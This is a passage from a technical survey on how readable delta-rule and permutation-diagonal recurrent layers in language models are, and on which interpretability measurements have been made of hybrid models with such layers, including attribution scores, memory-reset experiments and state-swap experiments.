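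Even when there is only one route, the tokens in between matter, because changing any one of them can send the route to a different coordinate, which is impossible with diagonal decays. To explain a weight, an analyst still has to follow the route token by token, but this takes only one lookup per token.

### Training and testing PD-SSM

The layer computes P by mixing K learned matrices with token-dependent weights, then keeping only the largest entry in each column. This last step, called a hardmax, makes training difficult because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Terzić and colleagues therefore use the hardmax in the forward pass and the derivative of a softmax in the backward pass. Using a softmax in the forward pass too would give every column many nonzero entries, so paths would branch again.

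The experiments covered four small automata, including parity and modular arithmetic, using two-layer models trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. Averaged over tasks and five runs, PD-SSM reached 98.8% accuracy, Gated DeltaProduct 79.5%, DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues 77.1%, and a version of PD-SSM without P, which leaves complex diagonal decays, 73.6%. Guessing would give 35%. The LSTM, a nonlinear recurrent network, was essentially perfect.

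A harder test used A_5 and S_5 and varied how many different rearrangements could appear in the input. These are the best accuracies from three runs:

| Group | Different rearrangements in the input | Gated DeltaProduct, one layer | Gated DeltaProduct, two layers | PD-SSM, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A_5 | 2 | 97.9 | – | 100 |
| A_5 | 12 | 60.5 | 68.4 | 100 |
| S_5 | 4 | 88.7 | 84.7 | 100 |
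| S_5 | 8 | 57.4 | 62.2 | 100 |
| S_5 | 32 | 1.23 | – | 1.07 |

Guessing among 120 arrangements would be right 0.83% of the time, so both architectures failed on the last task. PD-SSM's failure must come from training, because it had 32 matrices to choose from, one for each rearrangement, and in theory a single layer with one coordinate per arrangement can represent any such system. DeltaProduct's lower scores may also depend on the training recipe, because a single layer with four updates per token learned S_5 in experiments by Siems and colleagues.

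Terzić and colleagues also wrote the task as English sentences. Sentences about travelling by bus or plane moved an agent around a ring of places, sentences about walking or running moved it between rings, and together these moves formed A_5. They replaced the last layer of a frozen Qwen 2.5 model with a single trainable recurrent layer. PD-SSM solved the task and generalized to longer sequences of sentences than it had seen in training, whereas diagonal layers failed even at the training length. Complex diagonal decays did not even learn parity, although they can represent it.

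### What the restriction costs on real text

The original PD-SSM was too slow for large models. A Mamba-2 model with the same number of parameters ran more than 40 times faster. In *FLASH PD-SSM*, Carzaniga, Menet and colleagues (2026) removed the mixing step. For each token, the layer now uses the highest-scoring matrix from a fixed list, where each score is the dot product of the layer's input with a learned vector. This brought training speed to within 6% of DeltaNet's for models of up to 3 billion parameters. Average accuracy on the four automata fell slightly, to 96.3%.

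The change also helps an analyst because, apart from the factors in D, a trained head now has a finite list of transitions that can be printed. At the proportions Carzaniga and colleagues suggest, a layer with a 2,048-dimensional input would have about 45 heads, each with about 45 matrices, and each matrix would be a list of about 45 destinations. Roughly 90,000 integers would therefore describe all of the layer's routing.

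However, networks made only of these layers were weaker language models than DeltaNet. Carzaniga and colleagues trained both on 20 billion tokens. At 230 million parameters, the training loss was 2.58 for FLASH PD-SSM and 2.50 for DeltaNet. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 41.8% for FLASH PD-SSM and 42.8% for DeltaNet. Most of this deficit came from LAMBADA, where the model must predict the last word of a passage by recalling information from the context. FLASH PD-SSM scored 19.7% on it and DeltaNet scored 30.8%.

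This does not yet show that making a model readable makes it perform worse. Carzaniga and colleagues suspect the training method, because the substitute gradients can be biased. A DeltaNet head also stores a matrix, which holds more associations than the vector stored by a PD-SSM head. A fair test of branching would put both kinds of transition into layers with the same state and the same way of writing to it.

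Mixing the two layers removed the deficit. Replacing every third DeltaNet layer with FLASH PD-SSM gave a loss of 2.49 and an average accuracy of 43.1%. In a 3-billion-parameter hybrid model with attention, trained on 500 billion tokens, replacing eight Gated DeltaNet layers with FLASH PD-SSM raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 59.7%. But replacing all the Gated DeltaNet layers with Mamba-2 gave 59.4%. Anyone analyzing such a mixture would still have to deal with the remaining delta-rule layers.

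In a task closer to state tracking, models read descriptions of boxes and had to keep track of their changing contents. Carzaniga and colleagues inserted up to four new layers into frozen hybrid models, trained the new layers on texts with at most six changes, and tested the models on texts with up to 26. FLASH PD-SSM beat DeltaNet by 1 to 8 percentage points in all seven models they tried.

Branching does let a layer compute more, although it isn't needed to track a system with finitely many states. A weighted automaton multiplies numbers along each run through its states and adds up the results of all runs. A deterministic one has only one run per text, just as each coordinate in PD-SSM has only one route. Merrill and colleagues proved that one PD layer can recognize any language that a deterministic weighted automaton defines by the sign of its output. Four layers of DeltaNet or RWKV-7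 can compute the output of any weighted automaton, including those that add up many runs. Whether PD layers can match this depends on the same unproven assumptions about complexity classes as before.

### The number of paths depends on the split

DeltaNet can track cups without branching. Its transition for swap A is a permutation matrix, which has one nonzero entry in each column. Yet when the brackets are multiplied out, each swap doubles the number of chains, giving 2^n chains for n swaps.

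Suppose a text repeats swap A ten times. There are 1,024 chains from position 1 back to position 1. The direct chain has the value 1, and a chain through m of the ten keys has the value ½(-2)^m, so the longest chain's value is 512. The absolute values add up to 29,525, but the signed sum is 1. If we instead read the matrices as permutations, the ball follows a single route, moving back and forth between two positions and ending where it began.

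Both expansions are exact and describe the same product. They differ because the chain expansion writes a swap as the identity plus a correction, which has to cancel what the identity left in place. So a count of paths alone can't show that a layer is hard to analyze, because it may only reflect a poor choice of how to divide the matrices.

It is hard to find a good way to divide the computation into paths. It can be expanded into chains for any keys, but it follows single routes only in the right basis. A trained DeltaNet head need not use that basis, because rotating all its keys and queries together leaves its output unchanged but generally turns a permutation matrix into a dense one. PD-SSM avoids this problem because its design ties the routes to the coordinates.

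The basis that avoids branching is not always obvious. If we write each point of a plane as a complex number z, every reflection across a line through the origin turns z into a multiple of its conjugate, and the conjugate into a multiple of z. None of these reflections branches when z and its conjugate are the coordinates, although most of them do not commute. A DeltaNet head whose keys all lie in one plane can therefore avoid branching at β = 2, but not in general at β = 1, as the example with three keys showed.

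Having few routes is no guarantee of readability either. Terzić and colleagues give an extreme example, a recurrence with a single number as its state:

x_(t+1) = x_t + u_t √p_t

Here u_t is a rational number that encodes the input symbol and p_t is the t-th prime. The old state is never multiplied by anything, so each token has one path with a fixed weight. The square roots of different primes are linearly independent over the rationals, so the sum determines the entire input. With unlimited precision, a lookup table could therefore give the right answer for any automaton. Path expansion would be trivial, but all the computation would be in the table, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the text.

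### Reading a learned solution by its algebra

If a trained layer has learned a group, an analyst might describe the layer by that group instead of by its paths. Siems and colleagues tried this for S_4, where they suspected that DeltaProduct needed only two updates per token because it was using the rotations of a cube.

Siems and colleagues therefore predicted that both write strengths would be close to 2, since a rotation takes two reflections, and that the keys would lie in a three-dimensional space. The model had a single layer with 12 heads of 32 dimensions. They gave it all 24 rearrangements and recorded both write strengths, β, in every head. Both were close to 2 in only one head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to that head's keys. Three directions accounted for more than 95% of the variance.

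The rotations of a cube fit both findings, but building rearrangements from swaps fits only the finding about the keys. Swaps would give keys of the form (e_i - e_j)/√2, which for four objects also span only three dimensions. However, half of the 24 rearrangements need an odd number of swaps, which two reflections cannot provide, so the write strengths rule out this alternative.

The software used for the component analysis subtracts the average key first, so the keys could share a fourth direction that the analysis would not show. Both measurements also come from observing the intact model. Disabling the other 11 heads would test directly whether this one is sufficient.

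The cube makes further predictions that are easy to check. Two reflections rotate by twice the angle between their keys, which fixes that angle for every rearrangement:

| Rotation of the cube | Number of rearrangements | Angle between the two keys |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° |
| 90° in either direction | 6 | 45° |
| 120° in either direction | 8 | 60° |
| 180° | 9 | 90° |

A stricter test would multiply the transitions for each of the 576 ordered pairs of rearrangements and compare each product with the transition for the combined rearrangement. If they all match, the product over any stretch of text is one of 24 known matrices, so the effective attention weight between a given write and query could take only 24 values, however many tokens separate them. With two updates per token, path expansion over 100 tokens would write the same weight as a sum over 2^200 chains.

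The cube's rotations also have a basis in which routes do not branch. Each rotation sends each of the three axes through opposite faces to one of these axes, possibly reversed. In the basis of these axes, every transition has a single nonzero entry, 1 or -1, in each column, so there are three routes at any distance. The transitions have the form of a PD matrix, except that their nonzero entries have a magnitude of exactly 1.

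A_5 is less convenient because its most compact representation does not have the fewest routes. DeltaProduct can represent it by the rotations of a dodecahedron, also in three dimensions, but no choice of axes removes the branching. If all these rotations only exchanged the same three axes, each 72-degree rotation would have to leave every axis in place, because it returns to the start after five repetitions and no other exchange of three axes does. All the 72-degree rotations would then commute, which they do not. With five dimensions, one per object, A_5 consists of permutation matrices and nothing branches, but a layer needs up to four reflections per token instead of two. PD-SSM, with its general construction and a linear readout, would use 60 dimensions, one for each arrangement.

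### Do language models learn groups?

The case for expecting readable algebra rests on generalization. A model that follows a system correctly over texts much longer than its training texts must represent the system's states consistently, so a small number of states and rules fully describes what the model does. This description does not grow with the text, and an analyst can test it on a finite number of combinations. Some language tasks are of this kind.

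But the S_4 experiment was unusually favourable because its input consisted of 24 symbols that stood for the elements of a known group, so the researchers knew what to look for. In a language model, the short convolution and the layers below make a word's transition depend on its context, so there may be no finite set of transitions to list. Most of what a model learns from text is also not state tracking, and a head can store and replace facts without erasures that undo each other.

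Some released models also face a mathematical obstacle. In a finite group, repeating any operation eventually brings everything back to where it started. But below β = 2, a delta-rule transition shortens every vector it changes, and no later transition can restore the lost length. The transitions can therefore form an exact group only at β = 2, which Olmo Hybrid can approach but Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear cannot.

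Those models could still have other simple structures. If a head's keys fell into groups that were parallel within each group and orthogonal between groups, then at β = 1 each token would overwrite one slot and leave the others unchanged. The transitions would commute and be diagonal in the basis of the slots. The overlaps of 0.24 or more reported earlier for Kimi Delta Attention and Gated DeltaNet-2 suggest that typical keys are not grouped this way, although individual heads may differ from the average.

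The S_4 result therefore shows that a trained delta-rule layer can have a short algebraic description, but not that language models have one. Siems and colleagues measured how many dimensions the state effectively uses in their own language models, but that measurement cannot establish whether the transitions form a group.

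## What has been measured in trained models with delta-rule layers

Most measurements on full-sized language models with delta-rule layers come from methods that do not list paths. Some compare two runs of a model and divide the difference among the words of the prompt. Others remove or exchange the recurrent layers' stored state and record how the answer changes. These methods avoid having to track a rapidly growing number of paths, but they locate an influence without explaining how the weights produce it.

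### Dividing a measured difference among tokens

In DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues compute the log-probability of a response that a model has already produced, given the prompt. They then replace the words under study with end-of-sequence tokens and compute it again. The difference, ΔF, is the joint effect of those words. DeltaTrace divides ΔF into one signed score per token, positive for tokens that make the response more likely and negative for tokens that make it less likely. Keys, queries and gates may all differ between the two runs, so the method freezes none of them.

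The method works backward through the network like ordinary backpropagation but replaces derivatives with slopes between two points. If a function turns an activation a into h, and a' and h' are their values in the masked run, the slope is (h - h') / (a - a'). Multiplying this slope by the change in a gives the exact change in h, even when the change in a is large.

Products are harder to attribute because both factors can change at once. Suppose a head's output is a stored value times its effective attention weight. Masking lowers the value from 2 to 1 and, by changing a later key, lowers the weight from 0.75 to 0.25, so the output falls from 1.5 to 0.25. If we restore the value first, while the weight is still 0.25, the value accounts for 0.25 of the difference and the weight for 1. If we restore the weight first, the value accounts for 0.75 and the weight for 0.5. Averaging the two orders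 gives 0.5 to the value and 0.75 to the weight. An analysis with frozen keys would attribute 0.75 to the value and miss the remaining 0.5.

Gated DeltaNet contains such products at every step. Liang and colleagues split its update into five operations, which look like this with the state as a values-by-keys matrix:

T_t = α_t S_(t-1)

r_t = T_t k_t

u_t = β_t (v_t - r_t)

S_t = T_t + u_t k_t^T

o_t = S_t q_t

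Here u_t is the pseudo-value from earlier. *STEPQuant* (2026), a study of storing these states at lower precision, writes Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention as one equation with these same steps. DeltaTrace should therefore extend to Kimi Delta Attention, with a diagonal matrix in place of α_t.

Let primes mark the masked run, and let Δ stand for the original value minus the masked one. The changes are then

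ΔT_t = α_t ΔS_(t-1) + Δα_t S'_(t-1)

Δr_t = ΔT_t k_t + T'_t Δk_t

Δu_t = β_t (Δv_t - Δr_t) + Δβ_t (v'_t - r'_t)

ΔS_t = ΔT_t + Δu_t k_t^T + u'_t Δk_t^T

Δo_t = ΔS_t q_t + S'_t Δq_t

These equations are exact. Over the whole recurrence, they are equivalent to restoring the layer's inputs one at a time, from the last token to the first. Swapping the primed and unprimed factors gives another exact set, which restores the inputs from first to last. DeltaTrace passes slopes backward through both sets and averages the results within each layer.

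The change in the key, Δk_t, appears in two of the lines, once where the layer reads the old value and once where it writes the correction. DeltaTrace adds the two slopes, so which role mattered cannot be determined from a score.

The scores add up to ΔF because every operation preserves the total. Each rule expresses the change in an operation's output as a weighted sum of the changes in its inputs. If m_out is the slope of F with respect to the output, and D_j holds the weights for input j, then

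⟨m_out, Δout⟩ = Σ_j ⟨D_j^T m_out, Δin_j⟩

The left side is the output's contribution to ΔF, and the right side divides it among the inputs. Where several operations use the same activation, their slopes add. The backward pass starts at F, with a slope of 1 and a contribution of ΔF, and ends at the token embeddings, where the contributions still sum to ΔF. Tokens that are the same in both runs get a score of zero, even if the effect of the other tokens depends on them.

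The order of restoration changes the individual scores but not their total. Suppose that the only difference between the two runs is that three successive tokens each have a decay of 0.5 in the masked run and 1 in the original. Restoring all three raises their product by 0.875. The three decays play identical roles, so an even division would give each about 0.29. Averaging only the forward and reverse orders instead gives 0.3125 to the first and last and 0.25 to the middle one. Small differences between scores can therefore come from the way the scores are calculated.

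### How well the scores predict deletions

Liang and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen3.5-9B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They masked the prompt's tokens in 20 steps, highest-scoring first, and recomputed the log-probability of the response after each step. They rescaled the results so that the full prompt has value 1 and the fully masked prompt 0. RISE is the area under the curve of these values. Lower is better, because a good ranking first removes the evidence the model depends on.

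Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) also tests the size of the attribution scores. At each step, it compares the share of positive attribution that belongs to tokens not yet masked with the remaining response score, and adds the gap to the curve as a penalty. A method that ranks the tokens correctly but scores the top token far too high would have a good RISE and a poor MAS.

The comparison was with FlashTrace, an attribution method that follows importance backward from a response of many tokens to its sources. DeltaTrace had the lower RISE on 9 tasks and the lower MAS on 12. These are the results for five of the tasks:

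| Task | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace | MAS, FlashTrace | MAS, DeltaTrace | Evidence found, FlashTrace | Evidence found, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up 2 keys | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.255 | 0.131 | 52.9% | 71.9% |
| Looking up 8 keys | 0.370 | 0.403 | 0.439 | 0.589 | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Following a variable through 10 assignments | 0.154 | 0.156 | 0.231 | 0.204 | 81.9% | 94.2% |
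| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.313 | 0.237 | 58.3% | 95.8% |
| MATH | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.484 | 0.337 | – | – |

The last two columns give the share of annotated evidence found among the highest-ranked tokens. For HotpotQA, they give the share of questions for which the ranking found every supporting fact within 30% of the text. DeltaTrace found more evidence than the other method on every annotated task, but both found little when the question asked for eight keys.

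The deletion test somewhat favours DeltaTrace because the test masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that defines ΔF. The test also can't isolate the effect of DeltaTrace's treatment of the recurrence, because a quarter of the model's layers are ordinary attention. DeltaTrace had a similar advantage on Qwen3-8B, a transformer with no recurrent layers, where it had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. Much of the gain probably comes from using finite differences throughout the network.

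DeltaTrace gives a coarser result than LaTIM and the implicit attention matrices, which assign a score to each pair of tokens within a layer. It assigns each token a single score that combines the effects of every layer and head, so it identifies which tokens mattered but not which overlaps between keys made them matter.

### Keeping only one kind of memory

A hybrid model can carry information from a context to a later question in its recurrent states or in its KV cache, the stored keys and values of its attention layers. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately with a split-prefill experiment. The model reads the context normally, and before it reads the question, the researchers keep either the cache or the recurrent state and reset the other.

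The recurrent state in this experiment includes the recent inputs stored for each layer's short convolution. In Gated DeltaNet, as *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) explains, these inputs affect both what the layer reads and what it writes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the matrix S_t.

In one task, the context was a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the question asked for one of its values. In another, the context told the model to answer only in a certain language, and an English question followed. The table gives accuracy in percent:

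| Model | Recurrent layers | Lookup, cache only | Lookup, recurrent state only | Language, cache only | Language, recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Gated DeltaNet | 89 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Gated DeltaNet | 94 | 0 | 1 | 62 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Gated DeltaNet | 99 | 0 | 8 | 83 |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B | Gated DeltaNet | 99 | 0 | 1 | 72 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | Kimi Delta Attention | 94 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
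| Falcon-H1-3B | Mamba | 64 | 0 | 1 | 79 |
| Falcon-H1-7B | Mamba | 99 | 0 | 5 | 61 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Mamba | 85 | 0 | 25 | 41 |
| Jamba2-3B | Mamba | 77 | 0 | 7 | 55 |

With both the cache and the recurrent state, every model except Jamba2-3B scored at least 99% on the lookup and at least 92% on following the language instruction. Exact retrieval therefore depended on the cache, and following the instruction depended mostly on the recurrent state. With only the cache, Qwen3.5-9B gave the required language's English name 90% of the time when asked, but answered in that language only 5% of the time, so missing information does not fully explain the difference between the two memories.

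The models with delta-rule layers do not stand out on these two tasks. They differ somewhat when the context assigns a persona, such as a pirate. All five kept more of the persona through the recurrent state than through the cache, whereas Falcon-H1-7B and Falcon-H1-34B did the reverse. But Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in every layer, and this layout could explain the difference. Jamba, which alternates attention and Mamba layers, behaved like the delta-rule models.

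Resetting a memory puts a model in a condition that does not occur in normal use, and this could itself cause some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, called state-swap, in which they combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another that had a different dictionary and language instruction. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B took the value from the cache's context and the language from the recurrent state's context in every example. Kimi-Linear did so in at least 98% of examples and Olmo-Hybrid in at least 94%.

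The recurrent state retains some information about individual words. In one test, models read lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and were asked whether a related word missing from the list, such as "sleep", had appeared. With only the recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B wrongly answered yes for 87% of the lists, compared with 10% when the missing word was unrelated. With only the cache, it made neither mistake. The Mamba-based Falcon-H1-3B showed the same effect more weakly, at 45%, so overlapping keys in the delta rule may not fully explain why related words are confused.

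These experiments can fail silently because many implementations use a restored recurrent state only if the next input is a single token. If the question is passed in as a block of tokens, they start from an empty state instead. In one model, restoring the state had no effect at all on the output until the question was fed in one token at a time. An experimenter who missed this error would have wrongly concluded that the recurrent state contains no information.

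Split-prefill distinguishes where information is stored, but not which layers helped compute it. The delta-rule layers were active while the model read the context, so their outputs had already shaped the keys and values in the cache. A lookup that works with the cache alone could still depend on those earlier outputs.

### Recurrent memory that training leaves unused

A lookup score of zero is surprising for a layer designed to store associations. The 1.3-billion-parameter DeltaNet described earlier has no attention layers, yet it found a pass-key in 8,000 tokens of text almost every time. The hybrids may have learned to use only their attention layers for retrieval.

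Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested this by changing how a hybrid is trained. They used Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, and question-answering tasks with an average context of 84,000 tokens. They reset the recurrent state at the boundary between context and question to measure what attention carries across it, and blocked attention across the same boundary to measure what recurrence carries. Both kinds of layer worked normally on either side of the boundary.

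Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy but left its use of recurrence unchanged. Lee and colleagues then added a second loss, for which the model had to predict the answer with attention to the context blocked. The accuracies show what changed:

| Training | Both memories | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
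| With added loss for recurrence | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |
| With added loss for attention | 35.6% | 28.0% | 11.3% |

The low recurrence-only scores before this training therefore do not measure the limit of what the layers can store. But training the model to answer from attention alone also doubled its recurrence-only accuracy (last row), so part of the improvement may come from practice with incomplete information.

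With attention alone, the original model kept 63% of its normal accuracy on questions whose answer appeared word for word in the context and 46% on those whose answer did not. It kept 60% on questions that required one piece of evidence and 50% on those that required several. Recurrence thus seems to help more when the model has to combine or rephrase what it has read.

None of these results is specific to the delta rule. Nemotron-H-4B, whose recurrent layers are Mamba-2, also improved with the added loss, from 31.0% to 36.2%. The restrictions also act on all recurrent layers at once. They show that the layers carried useful information, but not which associations the layers stored or erased.

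### Swapping memories after the last attention layer

Some hybrids have recurrent layers after their last attention layer. If these layers retrieve a fact at the final token, the fact must come from their own memory. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) tested whether such retrieval happens. Its prompts contain facts such as "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", then ask where the ball is. The model must identify Alice as the owner before it can look up her location.

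At the final token, Kale and colleagues replaced the memories in the last recurrent layers with memories from another prompt. In one run, that prompt contained the same facts as the original. In the other, Alice and Bob had swapped places, so Alice was in the kitchen. Both replacement prompts asked about Carol's cup, which was in the hall, so neither memory came from a run that had answered "kitchen". They left the original question and all the earlier layers' computations for the final token unchanged.

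In four of seven hybrids, exchanging the places multiplied the odds of the answer "kitchen" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was strongest in Nemotron-H-8B, where it appeared in all 200 stories. Exchanging two places that the question did not ask about changed the odds in that model by a factor of only 1.06. Kale and colleagues also moved the facts to different rows of the prompt, and the answer depended on the person's name, not the row, so the layers were looking up content by key.

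None of these seven models has delta-rule layers. Six use Mamba-2, and four of those retrieved from memory: Nemotron-H-8B, Granite-4.0-H-Small, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 and Nemotron-3-Nano. The other two, Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, showed no retrieval, so having a stored table that a query can address is not sufficient. The seventh model, RecurrentGemma-9B, updates a vector entry by entry and has no such table, and it also showed no retrieval.

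This is compatible with the lookup scores of zero from split-prefill, because Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, whereas Kale and colleagues measured changes in odds. Multiplying the odds by 2.7 adds about one unit to the difference between two logits, but the last attention layer had usually put the original answer several units ahead, so the memory swap did not change which answer ranked first in normal operation. When Kale and colleagues left out that layer's update at the final token in Nemotron-H-8B, the share of stories in which the kitchen replaced the garden as the top answer rose by 22 percentage points. Split-prefill also removed the attention cache from every layer, which could prevent a model from forming a useful query.

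The lookup scores of zero remain the more direct evidence about delta-rule models, because they come from such models. In those tests, the released hybrids did not produce exact answers from recurrent memory alone, though recurrent memory may still have made a weaker contribution. The swap cannot be run in the same form on Qwen3.5, because its layers end with attention.

Other delta-rule hybrids might allow the experiment, but its result would be harder to interpret. Changing two stored values would alter only those two writes in Mamba-2, but in a delta-rule layer it would also alter the pseudo-values of later tokens with overlapping keys. These secondary changes could themselves affect the answer, so controls that exchange unrelated facts would matter more.

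### Single layers and single writes

Patching can narrow an effect down to one layer. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses it on Qwen3.6-27B, in which 48 of 64 layers are Gated DeltaNet. The paper replaces a component's output at the question's position with its output from another prompt, then measures how strongly the other prompt's answer appears in later layers.

When the model had to identify the language of a passage, most of the effect came from attention layer 39, and Gated DeltaNet layer 48 had about a twenty-fifth as much effect. When the model had to track objects as they swapped places, the two layers had comparable effects. This is only weak evidence that delta-rule layers help with state tracking, because layer 48 comes after layer 39 and could be passing on a result that attention had already found.

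For the language task, Mazaheri traced the attention layer's effect to a single head. He writes that no such breakdown is possible for layer 48, a Gated DeltaNet layer. But this kind of layer also sums the outputs of separate heads, so the breakdown is mathematically possible, and the obstacle appears to be the tools.

*WriteSAE* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to describe each individual write to a recurrent state in terms of learned patterns, called atoms. To test an atom, the experimenter replaces a real write with it and measures how much the model's predictions change. A good atom should change them less than deleting the write does, and deletion should change them less than a random replacement does.

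This order held in 89.5% of cases for a head in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses Gated DeltaNet. For a head in a DeltaNet model without decay, it held in only 17.7% of 395 cases, and the atom did better than deletion about half the time, the rate expected by chance. *WriteSAE* attributes the failure to the missing decay, because without decay the state depends on the whole history of writes and the latest write has little influence.

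The two heads come from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of decay. The DeltaNet head was also unusual because a single direction accounted for 97.8% of the variance in its state. Such a state returns nearly the same vector for every query, apart from its size and sign, so it stores hardly any separate associations. Both the atom and the deletion changed the model's predictions very little, so there was little difference for the test to detect.

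The result still matters for path expansion because, if a model's predictions barely respond to single writes, a list of effective attention weights could be exact and yet explain little about the model's behaviour. The test covers too few heads to show how common such weak responses are.

A circuit study traces a behaviour from the input through particular heads to the answer and explains it from the weights. A brief search found no such study of a pure DeltaNet language model. Siems and colleagues came closest when they examined the S_4 head, but that head belongs to a one-layer DeltaProduct model trained on a synthetic task.

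Some work directly compares the performance of diagonal and delta-rule layers. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares how well DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV-7 recall associations against a Mamba-2 reference with a state of the same size. It also tests the delta-rule layers with a short convolution like Mamba-2's, which it does not count as recurrent state. Matching the state size and the convolution removes two differences that complicate comparisons between released models. The same search found no comparably matched study of how well researchers can explain the two kinds of layer.
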